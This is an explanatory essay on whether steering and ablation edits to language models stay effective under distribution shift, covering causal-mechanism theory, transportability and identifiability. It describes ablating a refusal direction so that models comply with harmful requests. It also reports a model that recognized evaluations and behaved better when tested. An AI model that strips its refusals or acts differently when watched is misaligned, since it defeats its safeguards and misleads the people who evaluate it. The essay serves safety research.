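# Do modular internal representations make safety edits survive distribution shift?

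## What is a safety edit, and what would it mean for one to survive a shift?

A safety edit is a small, localized change inside a trained neural network, intended to alter one behaviour that matters for safety. In a language model, a network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, an edit might make the model more likely to refuse to help with a crime, or remove its knowledge of a dangerous topic. Developers can also pursue these goals by retraining the whole model or by writing instructions into the prompt. An edit takes less computation than retraining and, unlike a prompt, changes the network itself. Its appeal rests on the idea that the behaviour is located in a specific part of the network, so that developers can change it without affecting the rest.

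Whether behaviours have such places depends on how modular the network is. Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, try to recover the variables behind raw data. They assume that the world consists of mechanisms that can change independently of one another. Some researchers expect that a network that mirrors this structure can be edited in ways that keep working when the data change. The argument for this has several steps, and most experiments test only one.

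### Activations and directions

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers, using information copied from earlier tokens (the attention mechanism) and a transformation of the token's own numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. An activation, written h below, is one token's list at one layer. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

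We can picture an activation as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and a direction as an arrow in that space. For some concepts, the further an activation lies along a certain arrow, the more strongly the text expresses the concept. Braun distinguishes a weak version of this "linear representation hypothesis", in which some concepts are roughly directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all of them are. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for language models. Days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle rather than along a single direction. Editing along a direction requires only the weak version and some evidence that the behaviour being edited is one of the concepts represented this way.

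### The basic edits

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to refuse harmful requests more often. The developer collects English chat prompts, some harmful (how to build a bomb) and some harmless (how to bake a cake), runs them through the model, and records the activation at one layer for the last token of each prompt. The steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (mean of h over the harmful prompts) − (mean of h over the harmless prompts)

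Averaging cancels much of the random variation within each set but keeps everything that differs on average between them. If an activation is a sum of contributions from underlying factors, each along its own direction, then v is a sum of those directions, each weighted by how much the factor's average differs between the two sets. Harmful intent gets a large weight, but so does a rude tone if the harmful prompts happened to be ruder, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

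The simplest way to use v is addition:

h → h + αv

Here α sets the strength. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applies this at the layer v came from, at every token position, with α = 1. The addition moves a harmless prompt's activation towards the average harmful one, and the model refuses. It moves every prompt's activation the same distance along v. If, as a simplification, the model refuses whenever the activation lies beyond some threshold along v, then harmful requests that fell just short of the threshold now cross it, but so do any harmless requests that were equally close. The edit works only if there is a gap between the two groups and α is large enough to move the harmful requests past the threshold but small enough to leave the harmless ones short of it.

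In a real model, the layers above the edit, rather than a single threshold, turn the shifted activation into a refusal. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced this process in *What Drives Representation Steering?* One part of attention selects which earlier tokens to copy from, and another determines what information to copy. When they froze the selection at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families, so a refusal vector works mostly by changing what attention copies. The effect of v therefore depends on parts of the network that the developer did not edit.

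Directional ablation removes a direction. Let u be v rescaled to length one. The product h·u measures how far the activation lies along u, and the edit subtracts exactly that much:

h → h − (h·u)u

Ablating the refusal direction makes the model comply, which is the opposite of what the developer's edit does. Researchers use ablation to test whether a direction matters, usually at all layers and token positions at once. It can't be adjusted to produce somewhat more or less of a behavior. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and adds that the activation left after the subtraction may not represent anything meaningful in the model. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation produced nonsense text.

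Both edits so far change activations while the model runs. Ablation can also be built into the weights, because layers write their contributions through matrices. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*: each such matrix W becomes W − a(uuᵀW), where a = 1 fully removes the direction u and a smaller a only weakens it. Changing the minus to a plus amplifies whatever the activation already has along u. Addition can't be built into these matrices in the same way, because a constant offset does not depend on the matrix's input.

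The remaining edit uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all zero. Its decoder rebuilds h by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength zᵢ, with some error left over. To edit, one sets the strength of a chosen feature j to a value c and leaves the other features and the error alone, which amounts to

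h → h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

This edit adds enough of the feature to bring it to a fixed level, so the size of the addition depends on the prompt. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, using a dictionary of 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time. They listed the features active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently when set high.

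An SAE needs no labels, so nothing forces its features to match concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the known failures. In one of them, absorption, a general feature is inactive wherever a more specific one can represent the same information. For example, a feature in the model Gemma-2-2B that responds to words beginning with S stays inactive on the word "short", because another feature for that word carries the information. Deleting the S feature would therefore not affect how the model handles "short".

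### Three things called modular

In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found that machine learning has no agreed definition of "modular" beyond a whole that divides into parts. For safety edits, the word has three uses, each describing a different object.

"Modular" may describe the process that generated the data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) assumes that this process consists of autonomous mechanisms that do not inform or influence one another. If so, the mix of languages people write in can change without changing the mechanism that leads them to ask for harmful things. Whether the assumption holds does not depend on any network trained on the data.

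"Modular" may instead mean that each coordinate of the model's activations carries information about at most one underlying factor. The coordinates might be single neurons, SAE features or directions that some other method found.

Finally, it may describe the model's computation or its weights, meaning that some part of the network does one job and damaging that part impairs only that job.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Independent mechanisms in the world do not guarantee separate coordinates in the model, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* with an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input. If its internal coordinates are blended in any reversible way and the decoder undoes the blending, the training loss is unchanged, so it does not favor the unblended version. Separate coordinates do not guarantee separate computation either, because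 a concept can be readable from an activation that later layers don't use. Even a network explicitly wired as separate modules may not divide functions between them. Sun and Guyon describe an experiment by Béna and colleagues on a network with two parallel modules that compared the parity of two digits. The modules specialized only when the connections between them were extremely sparse, and a moderate number of connections was enough to entangle their functions.

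Negative results carry over just as badly from one set of coordinates to another. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for double dissociations, where removing one part harms task A and spares task B, and removing another part does the reverse. In networks with one common type of unit (tanh), sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of tasks with nothing in common. The score rose to 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. Most neurons contributed about equally to both tasks, yet the computations were partly separable. Saha and colleagues argue that syntax and meaning are also separable in language models, but there they checked which sentences lie close together in each subspace, which doesn't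 show what the model computes with those subspaces. They tested on held-out data and did not deliberately create a shift, so their results concern only separability.

### What can change after the developer builds the edit

Suppose the refusal vector works on fresh English chat prompts. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, this licenses the claim that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the developer has found the model's refusal mechanism or that the vector will work on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Conditions can differ from the tested ones in three ways.

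The inputs may be new, such as requests in Swahili, inside a block of code, or about a type of fraud that the developer's prompts never covered. Or the inputs may look familiar while the correlations among concepts are new. Suppose violent verbs appeared in most of the developer's harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, so that the vector partly represents violent vocabulary. XSTest, a set of test prompts for excessive refusal, includes the question "How can I kill a Python process?" The model's activations for that question may already have a component along the vector, and a strength that didn't affect answers to requests for cake recipes may make the model refuse.

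*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines these two cases precisely for image classifiers. It compares the training and test data on features that do not determine the correct label. Features that occur in only one of the two datasets produce diversity shift, measured as half the total difference in probability over those features. Features that occur in both, but go with different labels in each, produce correlation shift. This is measured by adding up how much the probability of each label given the feature differs between the datasets, with more weight on features that are frequent in both. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The definitions assume that the labelling rule stays fixed, which for refusal would mean that the line between harmful and harmless does not move. Most of the training methods compared in the paper beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.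 The paper tested classifiers rather than edits, but this result is a good reason to ask which kind of shift any robustness claim is based on.

New inputs and new correlations are distribution shifts in the strict sense, because the data change while the model stays the same. Later training changes the model itself. This can change where an edit should be made. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that the layer and token position at which researchers find a refusal direction may differ after fine-tuning. Later training can also cancel an edit's effect without undoing the edit. Glass and colleagues wrote refusal ablation into the weights of five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.90 to 0.06. They then trained the models further on ordinary data. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction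 dataset, in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal, brought the rate back to 0.61. Across all their runs, however, training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models had recovered the behaviour in some other way. Researchers therefore have to test a model's behaviour to know whether an edit has survived, even if the edit is still in the weights.

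### Measuring survival

The most obvious measure is whether the target behaviour still changes. Glass and colleagues express it as a ratio they call preservation:

P = (original rate − rate after further training) / (original rate − rate after the edit)

A value of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means none does. Their refusal edits averaged 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that score well. For a distribution shift, the analogous ratio is the edit's effect on the new prompts divided by its effect on the old ones. Averages can mislead, because a steering vector may push some prompts the wrong way while the mean moves as intended. The result also depends on how refusals are counted. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which steers the Qwen3 model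 towards refusal, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A list of English phrases would miss refusals in Swahili, so a working edit would appear to have failed.

The goal in that study was for the model to refuse everything, harmful or harmless. The developer in the running example does not want that, so a second measure is whether the edit leaves other behaviours unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues show that an edit can increase refusals of unsafe prompts while badly damaging other behaviours. At their higher setting, refusals of unsafe prompts on the WildGuard benchmark rose from 58% to 96%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6% to 68%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.5% to 35.6%. They had chosen the feature using a sample of WildGuard prompts, so the refusal figures come from the same kind of data used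 to build the edit. An edit that is selective on that data could still affect unrelated behaviour on new data, and only a test of unrelated behaviour on the new data would reveal this.

The third measure is whether the size of the effect is predictable. A developer picks α by trying several values on English prompts and has to trust that the chosen value has about the same effect on other data. Testing a single strength is not enough even on familiar data. Shi and colleagues recommend measuring the response over a range of strengths, along with preserved behaviours and general ability, because a score at one strength doesn't show the trade-offs among them. In one benchmark they review, raising the strength of an edit at a later layer made a concept steadily more present in the text, but at an earlier layer its presence rose and then fell. If a model needs twice the strength in Swahili, it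 would still answer harmful requests in Swahili at the English setting. The effect can also be stronger than intended. Glass and colleagues wrote an edit for brevity into Llama-3-8B, which cut its average reply from 130 tokens to 76, and after supervised fine-tuning the average was 64. Preservation was 1.22, meaning the edit survived but its effect was 22% larger than before fine-tuning.

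## What does the independence of causal mechanisms predict about an edit?

An edit built on English chat prompts has no obvious reason to work on other inputs. Those who expect it to might appeal to the independence of causal mechanisms (ICM), a principle about how the world produces data. ICM gives grounds for expecting a distribution shift to leave most of the processes behind the data unchanged, but not for expecting an edit to keep the same effect.

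### The principle

A causal model starts with a graph in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. If the graph has no loops and leaves out no common causes, the joint probability of all the variables splits into one term per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

Each term is a mechanism, the process that sets one variable given its causes. Probability theory allows many other factorizations of the same joint distribution, but only this causal one has one term for each process. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal factorization is P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude). Moving from Austria to Switzerland changes the first term, because the stations stand at different heights, but hardly changes the second, which reflects physics. In the reverse factorization,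 P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature), both terms change.

Under ICM, mechanisms are independent in two senses. Changing one does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. To make the second sense precise, Schölkopf and colleagues write each mechanism as a string of bits and call two mechanisms independent if compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. The first sense leads them to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

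The idea dates back at least to the 1940s, when the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that one equation in a causal model could change while the others stayed the same. By Herbert Simon's invariance criterion, the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. Economists called a relation autonomous if it survived changes elsewhere in the system, and Judea Pearl later made autonomy central to the modern theory of causation.

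Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove the contrast between the two splits for two variables. If X₁ causes X₂ and either mechanism changes, both terms of the reverse split change, unless the changes happen to cancel exactly.

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous topic, the cultivation of a certain pathogen. Let C = 1 when a prompt concerns the topic and S = 1 when it uses technical vocabulary. The topic affects the wording, and in this invented example P(S=1 | C=1) = 0.9 and P(S=1 | C=0) = 0.1. Half the prompts in the developer's data concern the topic, so a prompt with technical vocabulary concerns it with probability 0.9. If only one prompt in ten concerns the topic and P(S | C) stays the same, the share of prompts with technical vocabulary falls from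 0.5 to 0.18, and the probability that such a prompt concerns the topic falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Only the mechanism that determines how often the topic comes up has changed, but a filter that flags technical vocabulary is now wrong about half the prompts it flags.

The two mechanisms in this example are independent, since the frequency of the topic can change without changing how people write about it, even though the two variables have a correlation of 0.8 in the developer's data. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) warn against confusing independent mechanisms with independent variables, and note that machine learning researchers sometimes loosely equate "disentangled" factors with statistically independent ones. So even if ICM is true, a developer should expect the factors in a set of prompts to be correlated.

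The sparse shift hypothesis is also weaker than it may sound. Perry and colleagues' formal version requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, so a shift that changed 99 of 100 mechanisms would qualify. They also note that learning is impossible if changes can be arbitrary or adversarial. Someone writing a jailbreak looks for any change that defeats the safeguard, however many mechanisms it involves, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect a safety edit to work on the prompts it most needs to handle.

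### Four further assumptions

The argument from ICM to durable edits is roughly as follows. Topic and vocabulary have separate mechanisms, so either can change without the other. As Schölkopf and colleagues suggest, a network that represents them separately needs to adapt only a few modules to a new environment and can reuse the rest. Editing one feature of such a network would be like intervening on one variable in the world while everything else runs as before. Since most shifts change few mechanisms, they will seldom disturb whatever the edit depends on.

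This argument needs four assumptions in addition to ICM:

1. The model's features match the true factors.
2. The edit moves only one of those features.
3. Later layers use that feature in the same way after the shift.
4. The shifted data stay in the range where the developer checked the other three.

Each of these claims can be false even if ICM is true, because they are about the model, the edit and the tests, while ICM is about the world.

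Independent mechanisms in the data do not by themselves produce a separate feature for each factor, as the autoencoder with blended coordinates showed. (Theorems on identifiability set out what further data or constraints would rule the blends out.) *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) comes closest to linking the causal structure of the world to what a network learns. It proves that any agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and that the model is exact if the decisions are optimal. The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices under the different shifts, so it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. The agent could store that information in activations that mix the factors, with no separate direction for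 each factor that a developer could edit. The theorem also assumes robustness to many shifts, which is close to what a developer would like to establish.

*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on data designed to fit the sparse shift hypothesis. The data were pairs of images of simulated indoor scenes, taken before and after an action that changed only one or a few properties of an object. The network had to name the action, out of seven types performed on 24 types of object. A network with ordinary training was right 96% of the time on familiar combinations of action and object, but 36% of the time on new combinations of the same actions and objects. A classifier reading the network's internal representation of the action could name the object with about 87% accuracy, so the network had blended the two. A training penalty based on ICM raised accuracy on new combinations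 to 41%, and one based on sparse shifts raised it to 47%, though results varied by 13 to 18 points around these averages. Models built with the correct structure did considerably better than ordinary ones. This supports the argument's claim that separate features help under a shift, which the experiment tested directly, though on image classifiers rather than edits. The results also suggest that a network doesn't acquire separate features just because its data come from separate mechanisms.

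The assumption about later layers can fail even though new prompts do not change the model's weights. The later layers still compute the same function, but that function can respond differently to the same change in the activation, depending on what else the activation contains. Cheng and colleagues found that steering towards refusal works mostly by changing what attention copies from earlier tokens, so its effect can depend on what those tokens are. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that the effectiveness of steering can vary substantially with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and can fall under reasonable distribution shifts.

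The last assumption is that the edit's effect has been measured over the range of inputs where it will be needed. ICM implies that a stable mechanism exists, but not that anyone has measured it over that range. The physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same everywhere, but a curve fitted to Austrian weather stations is a poor guide to temperatures at 8,000 metres, where Austria has no stations. Similarly, a developer who has measured an edit's effect only on short English questions has to extrapolate to predict its effect on other inputs.

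### A modular space in which the edit fails

Suppose the first assumption holds perfectly. The model represents the pathogen topic C and technical vocabulary S along two perpendicular directions, each of length one, so we can write the relevant part of an activation as a pair of coordinates (C, S). The developer collects prompts with the frequencies above, computes the difference of means, and ablates the resulting direction to remove the topic.

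The difference of means in the first coordinate is 1 − 0 = 1. In the second coordinate it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because prompts about the pathogen are usually technical and the others usually aren't. So v = (1, 0.8), which has squared length 1.64, and ablation turns each activation h into

h − (h·v / 1.64) v

For a technical prompt about the pathogen, h = (1, 1) and h·v = 1.8, so the edit subtracts 1.8/1.64 ≈ 1.10 times v. For a plainly worded prompt about the pathogen, h = (1, 0) and h·v = 1, so the edit subtracts 1/1.64 ≈ 0.61 times v. The results for all four kinds of prompt are below.

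| Prompt | (C, S) before the edit | (C, S) after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| About the pathogen, technical | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| About the pathogen, plain | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) |
| About something else, technical | (0, 1) | (−0.49, 0.61) |
| About something else, plain | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The edit removes slightly too much of the pathogen topic from technical pathogen prompts, which made up most of the pathogen prompts in the developer's data, and leaves 39% of it in plain ones. It also pushes unrelated technical questions, such as those about plumbing or tax law, halfway in the opposite direction. It is unclear how the later layers would respond to a negative amount of the topic.

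An ordinary test on fresh prompts from the same source would miss all this. After the edit, the average value of C is −0.05 both for prompts about the pathogen and for other prompts, so the edit seems to have removed every difference between them. If people then start asking about the pathogen in plain words as often as they do about anything else, vocabulary no longer depends on topic, and the gap between the two averages grows to 0.39. If the association reverses, so that 10% of pathogen prompts and 90% of other prompts are technical, the gap is 0.78, more than three quarters of what it was before the edit. In both cases, only the effect of topic on wording has changed. ICM holds, the shift is sparse and the features match the factors perfectly, but the assumption that the edit moves only one feature fails because v was a mixture from the start.

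The size of the failure depends on how unbalanced the data were. If d is the difference between the two groups in how often S occurs, the edit leaves d²/(1 + d²) of the topic in a plainly worded prompt. With d = 0.2 this is about 4%, so a mild correlation does little harm. The developer could also avoid the problem by comparing technical prompts about the pathogen with technical prompts about other things. S then cancels, and the difference of means is (1, 0). But the developer would have to know to hold vocabulary fixed, along with every other factor that happens to accompany the topic.

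*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) applies ICM inside a model by constraining its features to be almost orthogonal, so that editing one interferes less with the others. That constraint would not help in this example either, because the features are already exactly orthogonal. A developer would succeed by editing the topic feature itself, but not by using the difference of means.

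Real edits often affect more than their target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards each of 67 behaviours and recorded how the other behaviours changed. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering towards one behaviour could change a second without the reverse being true. Overlap between two steering directions is symmetric, so it can't explain this asymmetry alone. Differences in how later layers use the two directions are a plausible explanation. Ong and colleagues could largely predict the side effects before steering. The size of the effects depended mainly on the target behaviour, and the model's unsteered activations indicated their direction. The experiment did not test whether edits survive distribution shift.

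### Fixed mechanisms and a shrinking effect

An edit can also lose most of its effect without anything going wrong inside the model. Suppose a refusal vector raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 60 percentage points when the prompt is in English and by 10 points when it is in another language. In the developer's test set 90% of the harmful prompts are in English, so the average effect is

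0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 points

After release, the model becomes popular elsewhere and the English share falls to 30%:

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 points

The edit's average effect has fallen by more than half, although its effect on each prompt, in English or any other language, is unchanged. Only the mix of languages has changed, so the shift is as sparse as possible.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a calculation is legitimate. They imagine a randomized trial of a treatment in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

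P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks quantities in New York. The notation do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to x instead of observing who takes it. The formula combines the effect in each group from the experiment with the group's size in the new population. In the refusal example, z is the prompt's language and the formula gives 25 points. With a log of the languages people use, the developer would not have to run the edited model on the new prompts.

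Transferring the result this way assumes that the effect within each group carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this assumption can easily fail if z is only a proxy for the variable that matters. Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, skills don't affect how people respond to treatment, and the two cities differ in their distribution of skills. If the difference arises because New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier in life, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but if it arises because New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. Without age, data on treatment, skills and outcome can't distinguish these cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone can't settle whether a result can be transferred, because that is a causal question.

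The group "other languages" has the same weakness. Suppose its 10-point effect is an average over equal numbers of French prompts, where the edit adds 20 points, and Swahili prompts, where it adds none. If the new users who don't write in English all write in Swahili, the true effect is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 0 = 18 points, so the formula's answer of 25 is too high. The developer would have needed finer groups, but might not have been able to tell that from the original data.

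Groups that the edit can change cause a different problem. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a biological marker that lies on the path from a drug to a disease. The drug changes the marker, so weighting by how common each marker level is in the untreated population gives the wrong answer. A developer would make the same mistake by grouping results by reply length, since an edit that produces refusals also shortens replies. Grouping by prompt language avoids this problem because the user chooses the language before the edit acts.

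Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal graph with an extra arrow pointing at each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. A variable without an extra arrow is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. They call an effect transportable if, in every model that fits the diagram, one can compute it uniquely from the original experiment and observations from both populations. If every variable has an extra arrow, no mechanism is assumed to be shared, and the original experiment doesn't help.

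In terms of the diagram, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts few extra arrows. When few mechanisms change, a developer who knows which ones changed and has measured the edit's effect in the right groups is more likely to be able to calculate the new effect. This does not make the effect likely to stay the same, though the original argument implied that it would. With a single extra arrow, pointing at language, the edit's average effect fell from 55 to 25.

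### What kind of evidence supports an edit

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should adopt this way of thinking. They first sort claims by the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation, using refusal as their example.

The lowest rung is association. The activations at some layer may predict whether the model will refuse, but that doesn't show that the model computes refusal there. The middle rung is intervention. Adding a steering vector and counting refusals shows how the vector affects refusal under the conditions tested. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a prompt, what change to the activation would have made the model refuse?

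Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the difference between the upper two rungs, interventions and counterfactuals, with a numerical example. Let Y = 3X + U, where U is random background variation with mean 0 and variance 1. If someone sets X to 1 in a fresh case, Y will have mean 3 and variance 1. But suppose we have already observed a case in which X = 2 and Y = 6.5. U must have been 0.5 in that case. The counterfactual keeps that value of U, so if X had been 1, Y would have been exactly 3.5.

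Joshi and colleagues hold that interpretability experiments rarely reach the top, counterfactual rung because they lack a model of what to hold fixed. This seems not to be a problem for questions about activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and a different activation, and so observe the counterfactual directly. But it remains a problem for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused had it recognized the harmful intent, because someone has to decide which change to the activation counts as recognizing the intent and nothing else.

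Counterfactual evidence, the top rung of the causal ladder, is not enough to show that an edit will survive distribution shift. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual about one prompt does not extend to other prompts without further assumptions. A claim about an edit's effect on new data is an interventional claim, on the middle rung, about a different population. Supporting it takes either an experiment on that population or an argument that the effect is transportable.

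Joshi and colleagues also propose that different tasks require different degrees of identification, meaning certainty about which internal coordinates correspond to which factors. Sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the factors only up to an invertible linear mixture and a constant offset, because a linear classifier can undo the mixture. Steering, they suggest, may require only separating a concept's subspace from everything else, even if the coordinates within that subspace remain mixed. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires each coordinate to match one factor. In the pathogen example, suppose a method had found the coordinates C + S and C − S. Half their sum is C, so a classifier could read the topic perfectly, but setting the first coordinate to zero would change both topic and vocabulary. The proposal explains how a concept can be easy to detect but hard to edit,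 though Joshi and colleagues leave finding the weakest sufficient condition for each task to future experiments.

A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers measured how often researchers claim more than their methods support. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned a rung to the method behind each claim and a rung to the claim's wording. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language from a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, and 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high. In a typical case, a paper replaces some activations, observes a change in behaviour, and claims to have found "the circuit" responsible. Saying that a steering vector "controls" a concept counts as the same kind of overstatement.

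The figure is rough, partly because the sample was not systematic. Seven AI models repeated the classification and agreed only moderately on the rung of each claim's wording (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.56). Some of the wording is also conventional. If "the circuit" just means "the circuit we found", there is no overstatement, and treating such cases as harmless lowers the rate to 47%. The study measures how a reader could take the claims, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. For a developer, it is mainly a reason to check what an experiment did before relying on its summary.

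Joshi and colleagues' most relevant proposal is to treat the generalization of edits as a problem of transportability. They see the known failures of model editing as predictable results of unexamined transport assumptions. They ask whether researchers could use the formal criteria to predict, before making an edit, which prompts it should generalize to, and whether they could design edits for transportable effects instead of success on familiar data. This is still a research programme, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework by making predictions in advance, which is much harder than explaining a failure afterwards. The framework is also hard to apply because nobody has a list of the factors that influence a language model's response to a prompt, whereas a selection diagram for a clinical trial might have five variables that doctors already know how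 to measure.

### Is success on well-chosen tasks enough?

The pragmatic alternative is to skip the causal theory and test whether the edit works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince you that you had made progress towards that goal.

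The post's main example is a steering edit. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn from this that the 0% was misleading without proving that the vector matched a unique factor. SAEs, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better than ordinary steering on this task.

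The DeepMind team expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to generalize better to new distributions than ordinary classifiers, reasoning that an interpretable classifier should be more robust. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction turned out to be mostly false when tested under a real shift. The prediction closely resembles the argument from ICM to durable edits, but concerns classifiers instead of edits.

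Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion depends on identification, which it was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal, and ruling those out is identification. They think the SAE result supports them because the training data did not determine which features would generalize, so the failure under shift should have been expected. This is a fair explanation, but the DeepMind team discovered the failure by running the test, and Joshi and colleagues do not cite anyone who had predicted it from identifiability theory beforehand.

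The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. The DeepMind post warns that researchers who optimize too hard for a proxy will overfit to its quirks. For example, a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The post therefore advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on a different distribution. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing provides some evidence of reliability.

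The pragmatic and causal approaches disagree about shifts that nobody has sampled yet. In the pathogen example, a handful of plainly worded test prompts would have revealed the problem, but a thousand more from the original source would not have. Neither approach supplies the list of factors to vary. A pragmatist could have written the plainly worded prompts without any theory of identification, but only after suspecting that vocabulary mattered. A causal analysis would have required an explicit assumption about vocabulary, but only if someone had thought to include vocabulary in the diagram. Once the list exists, the causal approach has an advantage because it can turn measurements within groups into a prediction for a new mix of prompts, as in the fall from 55 points to 25. Such predictions would strongly support the theory if they regularly came true for real edits, but developers would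 have little reason to use it if testing a few varied datasets anticipated failures equally well.

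## When can a learned representation be proved to separate the underlying factors?

The first of the four assumptions behind durable edits was that a model's features match the true factors. Whether data can guarantee such a match is a question about identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. It prints heads 84% of the time whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2. Even infinitely many flips would determine only the ratio μ/σ, so no method of analysis can recover μ and σ separately.

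The factors behind a dataset are harder to recover because the function that turns them into data is also unknown. We call the factors s, this mixing function f, and the observed data x = f(s). If x is an activation, f includes both how the factors shape the text and how the network turns that text into x. A learned representation is a guess at the inverse of f.

### Different factors, same data

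Suppose that harmful intent s₁ and rudeness s₂ vary independently across prompts, each following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

y₁ and y₂ also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for Gaussians that makes them independent, so they have exactly the same joint distribution as harmful intent and rudeness. A mixing function that first undoes the rotation and then applies f produces the same data from y as f produces from s, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

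An edit would have very different effects in the two cases. For a prompt with harmful intent 1 and rudeness 0, setting the first true factor to zero removes the harmful intent. Setting y₁ to zero instead reduces harmful intent only to 0.5 and also lowers rudeness to −0.5.

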